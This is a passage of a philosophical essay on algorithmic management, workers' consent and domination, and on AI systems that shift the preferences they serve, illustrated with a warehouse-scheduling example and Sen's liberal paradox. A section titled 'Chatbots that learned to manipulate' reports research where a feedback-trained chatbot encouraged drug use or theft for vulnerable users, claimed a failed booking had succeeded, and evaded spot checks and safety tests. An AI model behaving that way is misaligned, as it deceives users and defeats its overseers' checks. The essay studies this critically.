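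Both games kept people working, although drivers playing the second were more likely to resent the company. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Is Algorithmic Management Too Controlling*, an interview about her later research, Cameron says a driver might complete only a dozen rides in a shift but interact with the algorithm more than a hundred times. Many of these interactions give the driver a small but real choice. Even drivers who try to outwit the software by declining several rides in a row usually stay online, which is one of the company's main aims. Cameron calls the result a "good bad job", meaning work whose attractions hide its underlying problems.

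Cameron uses "consent" to mean enthusiastic compliance with rules, while philosophers usually mean an act that gives somebody a permission they would otherwise lack. A driver can give one without the other. Someone who resents every instruction may still have agreed to the terms, and enjoying conversations with passengers does not amount to agreeing to a secret pay formula. Cameron's findings therefore do not show that drivers' agreement is fake, but they make enthusiasm weak evidence that the terms are fair, because an absorbing game can make drivers enthusiastic under bad terms as well as good ones.

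The study can't show how common either game is. Cameron found about half the drivers by hailing rides, so she was unlikely to meet people who had hated the job and quit in their first week. The Institute for Advanced Study's *How Micro-Choices and Games Motivate Gig Workers* quotes her warning against taking her research to mean that gig work is all good or all bad.

### Domination by a kind master

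Philip Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997) focuses on the power one party holds over another, rather than on how their relationship began. Pettit argues that a slave whose kind master never interferes with him is still unfree, because the master could interfere whenever he chose. Pettit calls this domination. On this view, a good way out of a job matters because it limits the employer's power, not because staying counts as giving permission. If a driver could leave without losing anything, the company would have little power over her.

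Elizabeth Anderson applies a similar idea to ordinary employment in *Private Government* (2017). She argues that employers govern their workers, since they give orders and enforce them with penalties, including dismissal. She calls this government private when workers have no standing to demand an account of how their employer uses that power. She answers the objection that workers can quit by pointing out that Mussolini was a dictator even though Italians could emigrate. She also notes that workers and employers negotiate only some of the terms of employment. The law sets many of the others, much as it once set the powers a husband gained over a woman who agreed to marry him.

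The economist Tyler Cowen, replying in the same book, thinks Anderson exaggerates the problem, because employers compete for staff and have reasons to treat them well. This may be true of a programmer with five job offers, as long as demand for programmers stays high. It is less reassuring for a driver who has lost her account and has rent to pay.

Muldoon and Raekstad (2022), in *Algorithmic domination in the gig economy*, extend the argument to ride-hailing and food delivery. They argue that some algorithms help sustain a system of people and technology through which a company's owners and managers dominate its workers.

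Workers can be subject to arbitrary decisions under software as well as under a foreman. Even if the software applies the same rule to everyone, the company may be able to change that rule whenever it likes. Suppose it raises the minimum acceptance rate for drivers from 80 to 90 per cent overnight, without giving them a say. A driver with 50 requests a week can now decline only five of them instead of ten.

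Under the domination argument, therefore, a company may not keep the power to rewrite pay rules or close accounts without answering to anyone, even if workers consent to that power and the company never abuses it. A strict rule is permissible if drivers helped to make it and can challenge it. The argument barely applies to work that is exhausting or dull under rules the workers control.

### Dignity, capability and meaningful work

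Faizal Dualeh lost his job at an Amazon warehouse for working below the required rate. He recalls his manager telling him that "the machine fired you", as the philosopher Orlando Lazar reports in *Trust the System* on the Blog of the APA. If Dualeh had agreed in writing to the rate and to dismissal for missing it, his consent would cover what happened.

Someone who starts from dignity could still object that an employer owes a person reasons for a decision and a hearing from somebody able to change it. In *The Moral Permissibility of Digital Nudging in the Workplace*, Ruehle (2023) bases a similar view on the philosopher Rainer Forst's idea that people have a right to justification. She writes about software that steers employees without orders or payments, and points out that employees often can't vote out their managers or avoid the firm's computer systems. She asks employers to justify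 such steering in advance and to give employees a procedure for challenging it. In Dualeh's case, the same principle would forbid a dismissal that nobody will explain or reconsider, whatever he had signed.

The capability approach, which Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum developed, judges arrangements by what people are actually able to do and be. Nussbaum's list of central capabilities includes bodily health, play and being able to work "as a human being", with room for practical reason and mutual recognition among workers. A courier might agree to work 65 hours a week, which leaves him injured and without time for friends. A capability theorist would object if the courier could not have paid his rent on shorter hours. The objection is much weaker if he could have but wanted the extra money, because Nussbaum aims to protect people's abilities without requiring anyone to use them. Her approach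 would therefore forbid some working conditions but allow many unwise choices.

Accounts of meaningful work concern the activity itself. In *After Virtue* (1981), Alasdair MacIntyre distinguishes rewards such as money, which people can get in many ways, from goods they can achieve only by becoming skilled at a particular practice. An employer could divide a skilled job into instructions so small that workers had nothing left to become good at. MacIntyre's view gives a reason to object even if the pay is good and every worker agrees.

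Such work may also affect people outside working hours. On the Blog of the APA, Lazar asks whether people who spend their days following a system's instructions will lose the habits of reasoning and arguing that democracy depends on. He quotes Anderson's remark that "by far the most important product of our economic system is ourselves". He is cautious about the more hopeful claim that democratic workplaces produce better citizens, because the evidence is inconclusive and there are few such workplaces to study.

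However, banning dull work would be hard to justify. Ana might want an undemanding job that leaves her energy for her band, and Cameron's relational drivers found meaning in a job that gave them few official ways to find it. The argument from meaningful work is a stronger reason to create better jobs than to forbid people from taking boring ones.

### Would a better manager or a better objective be enough?

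Human managers dominated workers long before algorithms did, as the couriers who had escaped bullying knew. So the domination argument is not a reason to return to human managers. But software lets a company change the rules for every driver on the same night, and a driver who wants to protest may find no one to persuade. In her interview with Knowledge at Wharton, Cameron recommends human involvement, an appeals process and no rigid performance limits. These measures would help only if the person hearing the appeal had the time and authority to overturn the software's decision.

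If the problem is what employers choose to optimise, as CEPS argues, a better objective function could improve riders' lives faster than a long fight over who controls the company. But a company that adopts a better objective by its own choice can abandon it next year, so its riders would be in much the same position as the slave with the kind master.

Collective bargaining deals with this more directly. A union can negotiate a fixed acceptance rate, notice of any change and a right of appeal, and then hold the company to the agreement. Bargaining also offers a way around the problem in Cohen's locked room, because workers who bargain together can improve conditions for those who stay. Christiaens (2024) goes further, drawing on the guild socialism of G. D. H. Cole to defend platforms that workers own and govern themselves. He acknowledges that such cooperatives face serious challenges in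 competing with existing platforms. Even in a successful one, the majority might give the worst shifts to a minority, as in Nozick's story of people who each hold one vote on everybody's life.

### Letting people vote on the algorithm

Workers can take part in designing software without owning the company. Some such projects don't affect how work is allocated. *Beyond Riding* (2025), for example, held nine workshops with 19 drivers and 15 passengers to explore games that could teach passengers about drivers' working lives.

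In *WeBuildAI* (2019), Min Kyung Lee and colleagues tested a design that did affect allocation. They worked with a charity whose volunteers drive surplus food from donors to organisations that need it. Choosing a recipient involves a trade-off, because the organisation in greatest need may be a long drive away. Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and the charity's employees all took part.

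1. Each participant built a model of their own priorities, either by choosing between pairs of possible recipients or by writing a scoring rule.
2. For each donation, every participant's model ranked the possible recipients.
3. The software turned the rankings into points, added them up and recommended the recipients with the highest totals.

Suppose three models vote on three food banks, with two points for first place, one for second and none for third. The driver's model ranks the nearest one first.

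| | Near | Middle | Far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Recipient organisation | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Charity employee | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 2 | 4 | 3 |

The middle food bank wins. It is the driver's second choice, and without her vote it would have tied with the far one. In the real system, the groups' votes could carry different weights.

Participants felt confident that the models represented their beliefs, and they considered the resulting procedure fairer. Lee and colleagues also found that the algorithm improved how the charity distributed food, and that building it helped reveal inconsistencies in employees' manual decisions. This is encouraging evidence that people without technical training can help write an objective function, but it comes from one charity, where interests conflicted less than they do in a dispute over wages.

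The volunteers could also turn down a long drive without losing income, which many couriers cannot do. A paid courier could have the same vote on the software's design, be outvoted, and then be penalised for refusing the trip. He would need a right to refuse as well as a say in the design.

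## When does serving people's preferences become managing their minds?

A courier's vote on the dispatch software, or his right to refuse a trip, protects him only if his preferences are his own. Software that serves people's preferences can also change them, which is sometimes easier than satisfying them.

Ana's warehouse shows how serving people's preferences can become managing their minds. Her dislike of nights, scored at 6, keeps her on days, because the day schedule scores 19 and the night schedule 18. Suppose the software can also send her messages, and stories about quiet roads and friendly night crews cut her dislike to 3. The software then puts her on nights.

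| | Day roster | Night roster |
|---|---|---|
| Judged by Ana's original dislike of 6 | 19 | 18 |
| Judged by her new dislike of 3 | 19 | 21 |

The software's best score has risen by 2, but the new roster meets Ana's original wishes less well than the old one did. An optimiser that updates its figures every week uses only the second row.

This can happen without anyone intending it. If designers let the software choose messages and reward it only for the score, it will tend to settle on messages that shrink the penalty. The score doesn't show why the penalty shrank. Ana's figure might fall from 6 to 3 because the manager pays for taxis home, which makes the night itself better. It might also fall, with the night no better, because the messages wear her down or because she has noticed that people who report a dislike get worse shifts.

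### A model in which preferences can move

Most methods for training AI on human preferences treat those preferences as fixed. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop this assumption. They start from the Markov decision process, a standard way to describe a series of choices, and add the person's changing mind to it. Their model has five parts:

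- $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$, such as who is on which shift.
- $\theta_t$ is the person's cognitive state, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions.
- $a_t$ is the system's action.
- $\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$ gives the probability of each possible next situation and next cognitive state.
- $R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$ is the reward function, which gives the rating that a person in cognitive state $\theta$ would give to that step.

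A person may rate the same step differently depending on her cognitive state. Carroll and colleagues call a problem normatively ambiguous when no policy (a rule for choosing actions) is best according to every cognitive state the person could reach. They define a system as influencing someone if her cognitive states are likely to develop differently than they would if it did nothing. This definition covers good influence as well as bad.

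In one of their examples, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob. He rates the first showing at −100, but it turns him into a believer who rates each later one at +100. If doing nothing scores 0, showing him the theories once totals −100, twice totals 0, and three times totals +100. A system that maximises the sum of his ratings over three or more steps will therefore convert him. The original Bob would want the system never to show him such material, even if he became a believer, while the believer would want it always to show him more.

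Most people side with the original Bob. But the same numbers could describe a boy who dreads swimming lessons and later loves to swim, and most people would then side with the boy's later self. Carroll and colleagues conclude that we may not be able to find the right answer from the formal structure alone.

### Eight choices of judge

They compare eight objectives, which differ mainly in whose ratings count. Suppose the messages to Ana take a week to work and only work while she is on nights, so her dislike is 6 in the first week and 3 afterwards. If each week is scored by her dislike at the time, a campaign lasting $n$ weeks scores $18 + 21(n-1)$, while leaving her on days scores $19n$. Leaving her on days scores higher over one week (19 to 18), but the campaign scores higher over two (39 to 38). The warehouse score combines pallets with Ana's wishes, whereas the model counts only the person's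 own rewards, but the comparison works the same way.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Result for Ana | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Ana as she is each week | Campaign, if planning at least two weeks ahead | Rewards changing her whenever later scores repay the cost |
| Final reward | Ana as she ends up | Campaign, even over one week | Ignores what she wanted before |
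| Initial reward | Ana as she began | Days | Holds her to old wishes |
| Natural shifts reward | Ana as she would have become without the system | Days, unless she would have come round to nights anyway | Can't help her improve on that path |
| Constrained real-time reward | Ana each week, with no change to her natural path allowed | Days | Rules out helpful influence too |
| Myopic reward | Ana now, looking one step ahead | Days | Misses later harm |
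| Privileged reward | The version of Ana that designers consider correct | Depends on the version | Somebody has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | Every version she could become | Days | May permit nothing except inaction |

The first two objectives resemble methods already in use. Recommender systems that learn by trial and error to maximise clicks over time come close to real-time reward. Chatbot developers come close to final reward when they train a model on people's comparisons of answers they have already read, as they often do. This training can reward the model for flattering or misleading the people comparing the answers.

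Initial reward looks safer, because a system gains nothing directly by changing wishes that it will ignore. But it can cause what Carroll and colleagues call lock-in. Suppose Ana's dislike of night work starts at 3, and having a child later raises it to 6. The system would keep her on nights, and might try to restore her old attitude.

An assistant that maximizes initial reward can also push people away from the preferences it serves. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. An AI assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then hate the life and rate each step of it at −10. An assistant that served his original ambition would still push him into poetry and keep him there. Objectives based on natural shifts or one privileged version of him can lead to the same result.

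Looking only one step ahead doesn't solve the problem either. A website that shows clickbait gets a click now and loses the reader's trust later, so a system that looks one step ahead chooses clickbait every time. A system that plans further ahead can account for the lost trust, but it can also benefit from slower forms of influence. Carroll and colleagues prove that, in simple cases with one irreversible change, influence becomes optimal over a long enough period if the average reward after the change exceeds the best average without it by any fixed margin. In the warehouse, a campaign that wasted 20 pallets would still produce a net gain by the twelfth week.

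ParetoUD, short for Pareto-efficient unambiguous desirability, is the most cautious of the eight in many cases. It accepts a policy only if every reachable version of the person rates it at least as highly as inaction. Among those policies, it picks one for which no alternative would be better for one version without being worse for another. It keeps Ana on days because her original self scores nights at 18. If her original dislike had been 4, both versions would prefer the night roster, scoring it 20 and 21, and the rule would allow it. For Bob, it allows only inaction.

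Inaction is also hard to pin down for a roster, because somebody has to work the night shift and whatever the manager did last year has already affected what people are used to. Carroll and colleagues admit that inaction can be difficult to define. They also assume that designers know everyone's preferences and how they change. The eight objectives have these flaws even under that generous assumption, so more data wouldn't be enough to remove them.

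### Limits on influence

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* takes a similar view, that deciding which of someone's changing preferences to serve requires further moral reasons. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, which they presented at a workshop in January and released more widely in July, try to turn such reasons into limits. They think ParetoUD would recommend inaction too often, and that influence is unavoidable and not always bad. Their system would maximise its estimate of a person's well-being, subject to five conditions:

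- **Inner coherence.** It should not create too much conflict between her short-term wants, goals, identity and values.
- **Reflective endorsement.** She should not reject how things went when she looks back at the end.
- **Bounded influence.** Her preferences should stay within a set distance of where they would have been under some baseline.
- **Epistemic integrity.** Factual errors that affect her preferences should not grow.
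- **Empowerment under uncertainty.** The less certain the system is about what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

Reflective endorsement has the same weakness as final reward, since Ana may well approve of nights once the messages have worked. Bounded influence is supposed to catch such cases. Let $\Delta_\theta(t)$ be the distance at time $t$ between her expected preferences with the system and under the baseline. Designers choose a total budget $B$ and a maximum $\delta_{\max}$, and require

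$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} \Delta_\theta(t) \le B \quad \text{and} \quad \Delta_\theta(t) \le \delta_{\max} \text{ for every } t.$$

Oddly, the budget can count a small, lasting change in taste for more than a large, brief one. If Ana's dislike falls by 3 and stays there for ten weeks, the change uses 30 units. If it falls by 6 and recovers after two weeks, it uses only 12. Kanwal and Tran describe the second condition as a limit on speed, but as written it limits the size of the gap, so it treats a shift of 3 overnight the same as a shift of 3 over a year. Designers could fix this by limiting the change from one week to the next.

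Choosing the baseline and the budget is harder. Kanwal and Tran leave both open, say that such choices involve moral commitments, and report no experiment with the framework. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), which discusses both their work and the dynamic-reward model, points out that people's values also change with their society. A system that held everyone close to their old preferences could therefore obstruct changes unrelated to the system.

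### Chatbots that learned to manipulate

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether the incentive is enough to produce manipulation. They trained a small chatbot, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to get positive feedback from users simulated by other language models. The chatbot had already been through safety training and at first behaved well in most settings. Within a few rounds of training, it was encouraging simulated users who wanted to take drugs or steal. In another setting, where its travel-booking tool always failed, it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip.

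In a further experiment, only 2 per cent of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to encourage those users while giving everyone else appropriate advice, so a spot check of ordinary conversations would probably have missed the problem. Mixing safety examples into the training did little to reduce harmful behaviour but improved the chatbot's results on safety tests. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations worked somewhat better, though it sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

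The experiment shows that a developer can produce targeted manipulation just by rewarding a chatbot for users' approval. It doesn't show how often commercial chatbots manipulate people, because the users were simulated and the vulnerable ones had background descriptions suggesting that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Real users rarely state such traits so plainly, but they do reveal a lot about themselves over months of conversation.

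Evidence from real users also suggests that a feed can change opinions. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that randomly assigned active American users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological to the algorithmic feed increased engagement and made users' political opinions more conservative. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect, which the University of St.Gallen, where Hodler works, attributes to users still following accounts they had found through the algorithm. The experiment changed opinions on current issues but not which party people identified with, so it may not have affected deeper commitments.

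How often someone uses a system may influence them more than the personal data it has about them. In *Tailored to you* (2026), researchers at Google DeepMind had 992 people ask language models for advice every day for five days. Several changes in how people dealt with the AI came mainly from repeated use rather than personalisation, but personalised models did affect people's attitudes to seeking advice and sharing information. Withholding Ana's records from the warehouse chatbot therefore might not stop it from influencing her.

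### How persuasive is AI?

The chatbot in Williams and colleagues' experiment learned manipulation by chance during training, but a company can also tell a model to persuade. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how well this works in four experiments. The 6,923 participants had text conversations with an AI model, a human persuader or, for comparison, a chatbot discussing something neutral. In the experiments on opinions, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which typically lasted 14 minutes.

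| Human persuaders | Average shift they produced, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best laypeople from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000. About eight more hours of coaching, with a tool that showed them what the AI would have said in their place, did not make them significantly more persuasive. But when Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write messages as short as the debaters' and send them as slowly, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

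The AI's advantage therefore seems to come from how much it can write. Its normal replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 for the limited version. Across groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could barely tell when a persuader was giving false information.

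In the last experiment, participants could donate any part of a small £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average donation by 6.6p, while the AI increased it by 21.3p, more than three times as much.

Most of the effect on opinions wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. One conversation is therefore unlikely to change anyone's politics much in the long run. But an employer's chatbot could talk to Ana every week, and the study doesn't show how large the effect of repeated conversations would be.

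People usually think that persuading someone with facts respects her mind more than flattering or threatening her does, so these results don't show that the AI manipulated people. But a person who receives 37 claims in 14 minutes can't check many of them. If false claims persuade her as effectively as true ones, presenting them as a reasoned argument does little to protect her.

### Choice engines and their critics

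Influence can also help people do what they already want. In *Liberal AI*, Sunstein (2026) defends "Choice Engines", AI systems that help people choose things such as products while leaving them free to decide otherwise. He thinks they could make up for missing information and for biases that lead people to harm their future selves. Because people care about different things, the engines would personalise their help. He accepts that a self-interested company could use the same tools to exploit people's biases, and calls for legal safeguards.

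A Choice Engine that knows Ana well might tell her that people who dread night shifts often mind them less after a month, and that the extra pay would clear her debts. If this is true, it's useful, and she can still say no. Sunstein could add that refusing to use the engine wouldn't leave her free of influence, because her employer would still try to persuade her to work nights.

Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* replies that an opt-out does not protect autonomy. It draws on John Stuart Mill's view that people develop judgement by making choices, as they develop muscles by using them. Someone who follows good advice for ten years may lose the ability to disagree with it well, even though she still has the right to. She would also find it harder to notice if the engine began to work against her.

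The essay cites an experiment in which Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave high-school students access to ChatGPT. The students did 48 per cent better on practice problems but 17 per cent worse on a later exam without it. A version designed to give hints instead of answers, tested in the same experiment, largely avoided this loss. The danger therefore depends on what kind of help people get and which skills they lose. Few people would regret being worse at comparing car insurance, but losing the ability to judge what kind of work suits them would matter much more.

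The essay's other objection is stronger. Sunstein wants engines to guide people towards what they would choose with enough information and without biases, but somebody has to decide what counts as a bias. Ana may dislike nights because she underestimates how quickly she would adapt, or because she has a settled view about how she wants to spend her evenings. If an engine treats her dislike as a bias, it will report success when she stops minding nights.

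Ana's behaviour may not show what she wants. *Recommended Selves* (2026) applies an argument from the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen, who held that choices alone don't reveal what people prefer. If Ana opens an advert for night work at two in the morning, she may want the job, be worried about money or be unable to sleep. A system that only counts clicks can't distinguish between these reasons or detect whether she wishes she could stop clicking. The system would have to ask her, and she would need a way to correct what it infers.

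### Preferences adapted to bad circumstances

People's wishes can also be a poor guide when no software has influenced them. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster describes adaptive preference formation, in which people come to want only what they can get, without noticing the change. He illustrates it with the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Elster distinguishes this process from deliberately training oneself to want what is possible, which he thinks is compatible with autonomy.

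Sen thinks such adaptation makes satisfaction a poor measure of how well people are doing, because those with very little may learn to be content with it. He discusses a 1944 survey near Calcutta in which 48.5 per cent of widowers, but only 2.5 per cent of widows, said they were ill or in indifferent health. The widows had probably learned to expect less, since they are very unlikely to have been so much healthier than the widowers.

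Martha Nussbaum's *Women and Human Development* (2000) describes Jayamma, who carried bricks at a kiln in Kerala for decades. Men at the kiln earned more, and only they could move up to better jobs. Jayamma accepted this as the way things were. An allocation system that asked what she wanted might have kept her carrying bricks and recorded her as satisfied.

These cases are awkward for anyone who wants software to leave preferences alone. Under initial reward, Jayamma's acceptance would be the standard, as it would be under a limit on influence that took her existing life as the baseline. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge this problem. But if designers may override any preference they consider adapted, they can dismiss almost anyone's preferences. A person who loses the use of her legs and takes up painting has also adapted, and it would be insulting to tell her that she doesn't really enjoy painting.

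A system can often respond by changing what is available to someone instead of what she wants. *Beneficent Intelligence* (London and Heidari, 2023) formalises part of Sen and Nussbaum's capability approach. It represents a person's freedom as the set of lives open to her, given her resources, her abilities and the society around her. On this account, an AI system assists someone when it helps her advance her own life plans while respecting her basic rights. Training Jayamma to mould bricks, and opening that job to women, would give her a new option, while messages praising brick-carrying would not.

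She might still prefer to carry bricks, but her answer would mean more once moulding was open to her. New options also change people, and someone who has tried moulding may never again be content with carrying. That influence seems much easier to defend than the messages, because she can try the work and judge it for herself.

### Rights over one's own mind

The dispute over Ana's messages is partly about whether her mind belongs to her protected sphere, as her body does. Some philosophers and lawyers have proposed a right to mental integrity, which would protect people against serious interference with their minds. A related proposal, cognitive liberty, would let people change their own minds, for instance with drugs or meditation, and protect them from others changing them without permission. In *The Battle for Your Brain* (2023), Nita Farahany describes cognitive liberty as a right to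 self-determination over one's brain and mental experiences.

These proposals differ over what counts as interference. Marcello Ienca and Roberto Andorno's 2017 article on human rights and neurotechnology narrowly defines a threat to mental integrity. The threat must involve direct access to someone's neural signals and manipulation of them, happen without the person's informed consent, and cause physical or psychological harm. That definition would cover a hacked brain implant but not a message sent to Ana's phone, however well the software had chosen it.

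Suppose instead that the manager secretly puts a drug in Ana's coffee, and her dislike of night shifts falls from 6 to 3. Nearly everyone would call this a serious wrong, even if the drug were harmless and she enjoyed nights afterwards. One explanation is that the drug changes her mind without giving her any reason to change it. A message can also work in nearly this way. Software might find that Ana agrees to almost anything after a double shift and save its offers for then, so that they work because she is tired.

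Extending the right to mental integrity to all unwanted influence would go too far. A colleague who praises the night crew may change Ana's mind when she would have preferred to keep it as it was. Sobel raises a similar problem about smoke, where a right against every small intrusion would make ordinary life impossible. A workable right would have to separate influence that a person can assess from influence that depends on her failing to assess it. That line is blurry, as the flood of claims described by Hackenburg and colleagues shows, but it would still allow the colleague's praise and rule out the drug.

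The right would also cover less than the argument from domination. Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, objects to companies having unaccountable power over what people think, even when the companies don't use it.

### Testing whether influence is legitimate

Under a disclosure test, influence is acceptable only if the person knows that someone is trying to influence her, and how. This rules out the drug in the coffee and most hidden experiments on workers. But influence may work just as well when people know about it. Hackenburg and colleagues note that earlier research did not find that labelling messages as AI-generated made them less persuasive. Even if Ana's employer told her that its software sends offers when she is most likely to give in, she would still be tired when they arrived. The test can also rule out harmless influence, such as a friend tactfully steering her away from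 an unhappy subject.

Asking whether a person endorses the change on reflection gives more weight to their own judgement. The boy who learned to swim passes this test, but so does Bob, who is glad that the system showed him what he now sees as the truth. More time for thought might help, because people can change their answers after careful deliberation or in a passing mood. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that designers have to understand why preferences changed before deciding which changes to follow. Even then, a thorough enough campaign could change the standards that Ana uses when she reflects.

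Making changes reversible does not fully solve this problem. Nobody has to decide which version of a person is right if she can always go back, but the study of X shows that going back takes more than turning the algorithm off. Users' feeds still contained the accounts they had followed while it was on. A change of opinion can also fade after someone has acted on it. She might vote or sign a ten-year contract because of a conversation that no longer influences her a few months later. On the other hand, a change can be acceptable even if it is hard to reverse. Learning to read is nearly impossible to undo, but almost nobody would count that against teaching children to read.

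Another test is what the person wanted before the influence began. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) proposes that systems learn people's meta-preferences, meaning their preferences about how their preferences should change. People often agree to have their preferences changed, as when someone asks a music service to help her get into jazz. If Ana asked for help getting used to working nights because she needs the money, the messages that wronged her before would be a service to her. This test gives the wrong answer in Jayamma's case, since she might never have asked anyone to raise her expectations.

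For the warehouse, prior permission seems the best of the four tests, because it blocks the campaign before it can make Ana approve of it. But an employer could easily satisfy this test by adding a contract clause that allows "attitude support for scheduling", which Ana would sign along with everything else if she needed the job. Her permission would mean much more if the employer asked her before each campaign and she could say no without losing shifts.

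## Can a protected sphere be written into an optimiser?

Asking Ana before each campaign protects her only if the software has to follow her answer. When new equipment raised her night output, a penalty of 6, applied as a weight in the score, no longer kept her on days, but a right to refuse, applied as a side constraint, did. Growth in the whole business increases the difference between their results.

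Suppose every worker in the original warehouse moves ten times as many pallets in every job, and nobody changes the penalty.

| | Best score with Ana on nights | Best score with Ana off nights | Ana's shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original output, penalty of 6 | 18 | 19 | Days |
| Tenfold output, penalty of 6 | 234 | 190 | Nights |
| Tenfold output, veto | Not allowed | 190 | Days |

The penalty would now have to exceed 50 to keep Ana on day shifts. The programmer could multiply it by ten too, but then her protection would depend on somebody updating the number whenever business improved, and the number would reflect the warehouse's output rather than anything about her.

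The veto needs no updating, but its price has risen from 5 pallets to 50, and somebody has to do without them.

The usual objection to absolute constraints is that they apply even when the result is disastrous. If the pallets hold insulin and patients will die unless Ana works tonight, a veto keeps her at home however many patients there are. In a footnote to *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick leaves open whether side constraints may give way to prevent "catastrophic moral horror". Threshold views say they may, because a right holds against ordinary gains but lapses when respecting it would do enough harm. Mazor thought the right lapsed in the case of the drop of blood that could save a billion people.

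For a single decision, a threshold can work like a large penalty. A veto that lapses when the gain passes 1,000 pallets produces the same roster as a penalty of 1,000 pallets. A threshold differs from a penalty mainly in restricting which gains count towards it. If only preventing deaths counts, the system will never put Ana on nights to move ordinary freight, even if a million customers would each get a parcel an hour sooner.

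Critics find it arbitrary that 100 deaths should justify overriding someone when 99 would not. Software does need an exact figure, but so do speed limits, and people accept those without thinking that one extra mile an hour makes a deep moral difference. A bigger worry is who decides that an emergency exists. If the manager can declare one, a false declaration would be enough to override Ana's veto.

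### Sen's liberal paradox

Vetoes create another problem when several people have them. The economist Kotaro Suzumura's *Choice, Opportunities, and Procedures* (2007) formally defines a person's "protected sphere" as a set of pairs of options that differ only in her private affairs. If she prefers one option in such a pair, society may not choose the other while her preferred one is available.

Most economists also accept the Pareto principle, that society shouldn't choose an option if everyone prefers another available one. Sen (1970) proved in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* that no rule for social choice can satisfy the Pareto principle, give at least two people one protected pair each, and work for every possible set of preferences.

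His example concerns a copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* and two people, Prude and Lewd. There are three options:

- **a**: Prude reads the book.
- **b**: Lewd reads it.
- **c**: Nobody reads it.

Prude would most like nobody to read the book (c), but would rather read it himself (a) than let Lewd enjoy it (b). Lewd would most like Prude to have to read it (a), and would rather read it himself (b) than leave it unread (c).

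1. Options a and c differ only in whether Prude reads the book. That is his business, so his right puts c over a.
2. Options b and c differ only in whether Lewd reads it, so Lewd's right puts b over c.
3. Both men prefer a to b, so unanimity puts a over b.

The ranking is therefore a cycle, with a over b, b over c and c over a. Whatever society chooses, either an individual right or a unanimous preference rules it out.

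The same pattern arises whenever two people's protected pairs share one option. If both people have the same pair, the conflict is immediate, because they might want opposite things. Sen's "work choice" case, from his 1976 article *Liberty, Unanimity and Rights*, shows what happens in the only other situation, where the pairs have no option in common.

Suppose Ivy and Jack both have part-time jobs when the chance of full-time work comes up. Each wants more work, but is envious enough to care even more about the other having less. In the table's invented scores, each gains one point for every half-time job they hold and loses two for every half-time job the other holds.

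| | Ivy's job | Jack's job | Ivy's score | Jack's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w | Full | Half | 0 | −3 |
| x | None | Half | −2 | 1 |
| y | Half | Full | −3 | 0 |
| z | Half | None | 1 | −2 |

Ivy's right to decide about her own work puts w above x, and Jack's puts y above z. But both people score higher under x than under y, and higher under z than under w. So w beats x, x beats y, y beats z, and z beats w. An allocator that added up the scores would choose x or z, and either Ivy or Jack would have no job despite wanting one.

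### Ways out of the cycle

Nozick answers that rights remove options rather than rank them. People exercise their rights first, and any social choice takes place among the options that remain. Prude declines the book, which removes a, and Lewd picks it up, which removes c. Only b is left, so there is no cycle. A hard constraint in scheduling software removes rosters in the same way.

Nozick avoids the contradiction by letting rights override a unanimous preference. The drawback is that both men would have preferred a. Overriding that preference seems acceptable in the book case, where the men agree because each cares about what the other reads.

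The philosopher Allan Gibbard proposed in 1974 that people can waive their rights. If Prude insists on c over a, Lewd will use his own right to replace c with b, which Prude likes least. Prude therefore does better to waive his right and read the book, which both men prefer to b. But once Lewd has given up the book, Prude would rather not read it, so somebody has to make sure he does.

Software raises a further difficulty for waivers because it could act on a predicted waiver without asking the person. A program with both rankings could predict that Prude would waive his right, then send him the book. It could also calculate what bonus Ana would accept for giving up her veto, pay it and put her on nights. But a prediction that someone would agree doesn't count as their agreement, just as a surgeon can't operate on a patient merely because the patient would probably have said yes.

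Sen preferred to limit the Pareto principle. As Suzumura reconstructs his solution, a "liberal" is someone who does not want all of his preferences to count. If Lewd is a liberal, he may still hope that Prude has to read the book, but he doesn't want that hope to influence the decision. Then the unanimous preference for a over b no longer counts, and Lewd reads the book. One liberal is enough to make the rights and the restricted Pareto principle compatible, provided the rights don't already conflict with one another.

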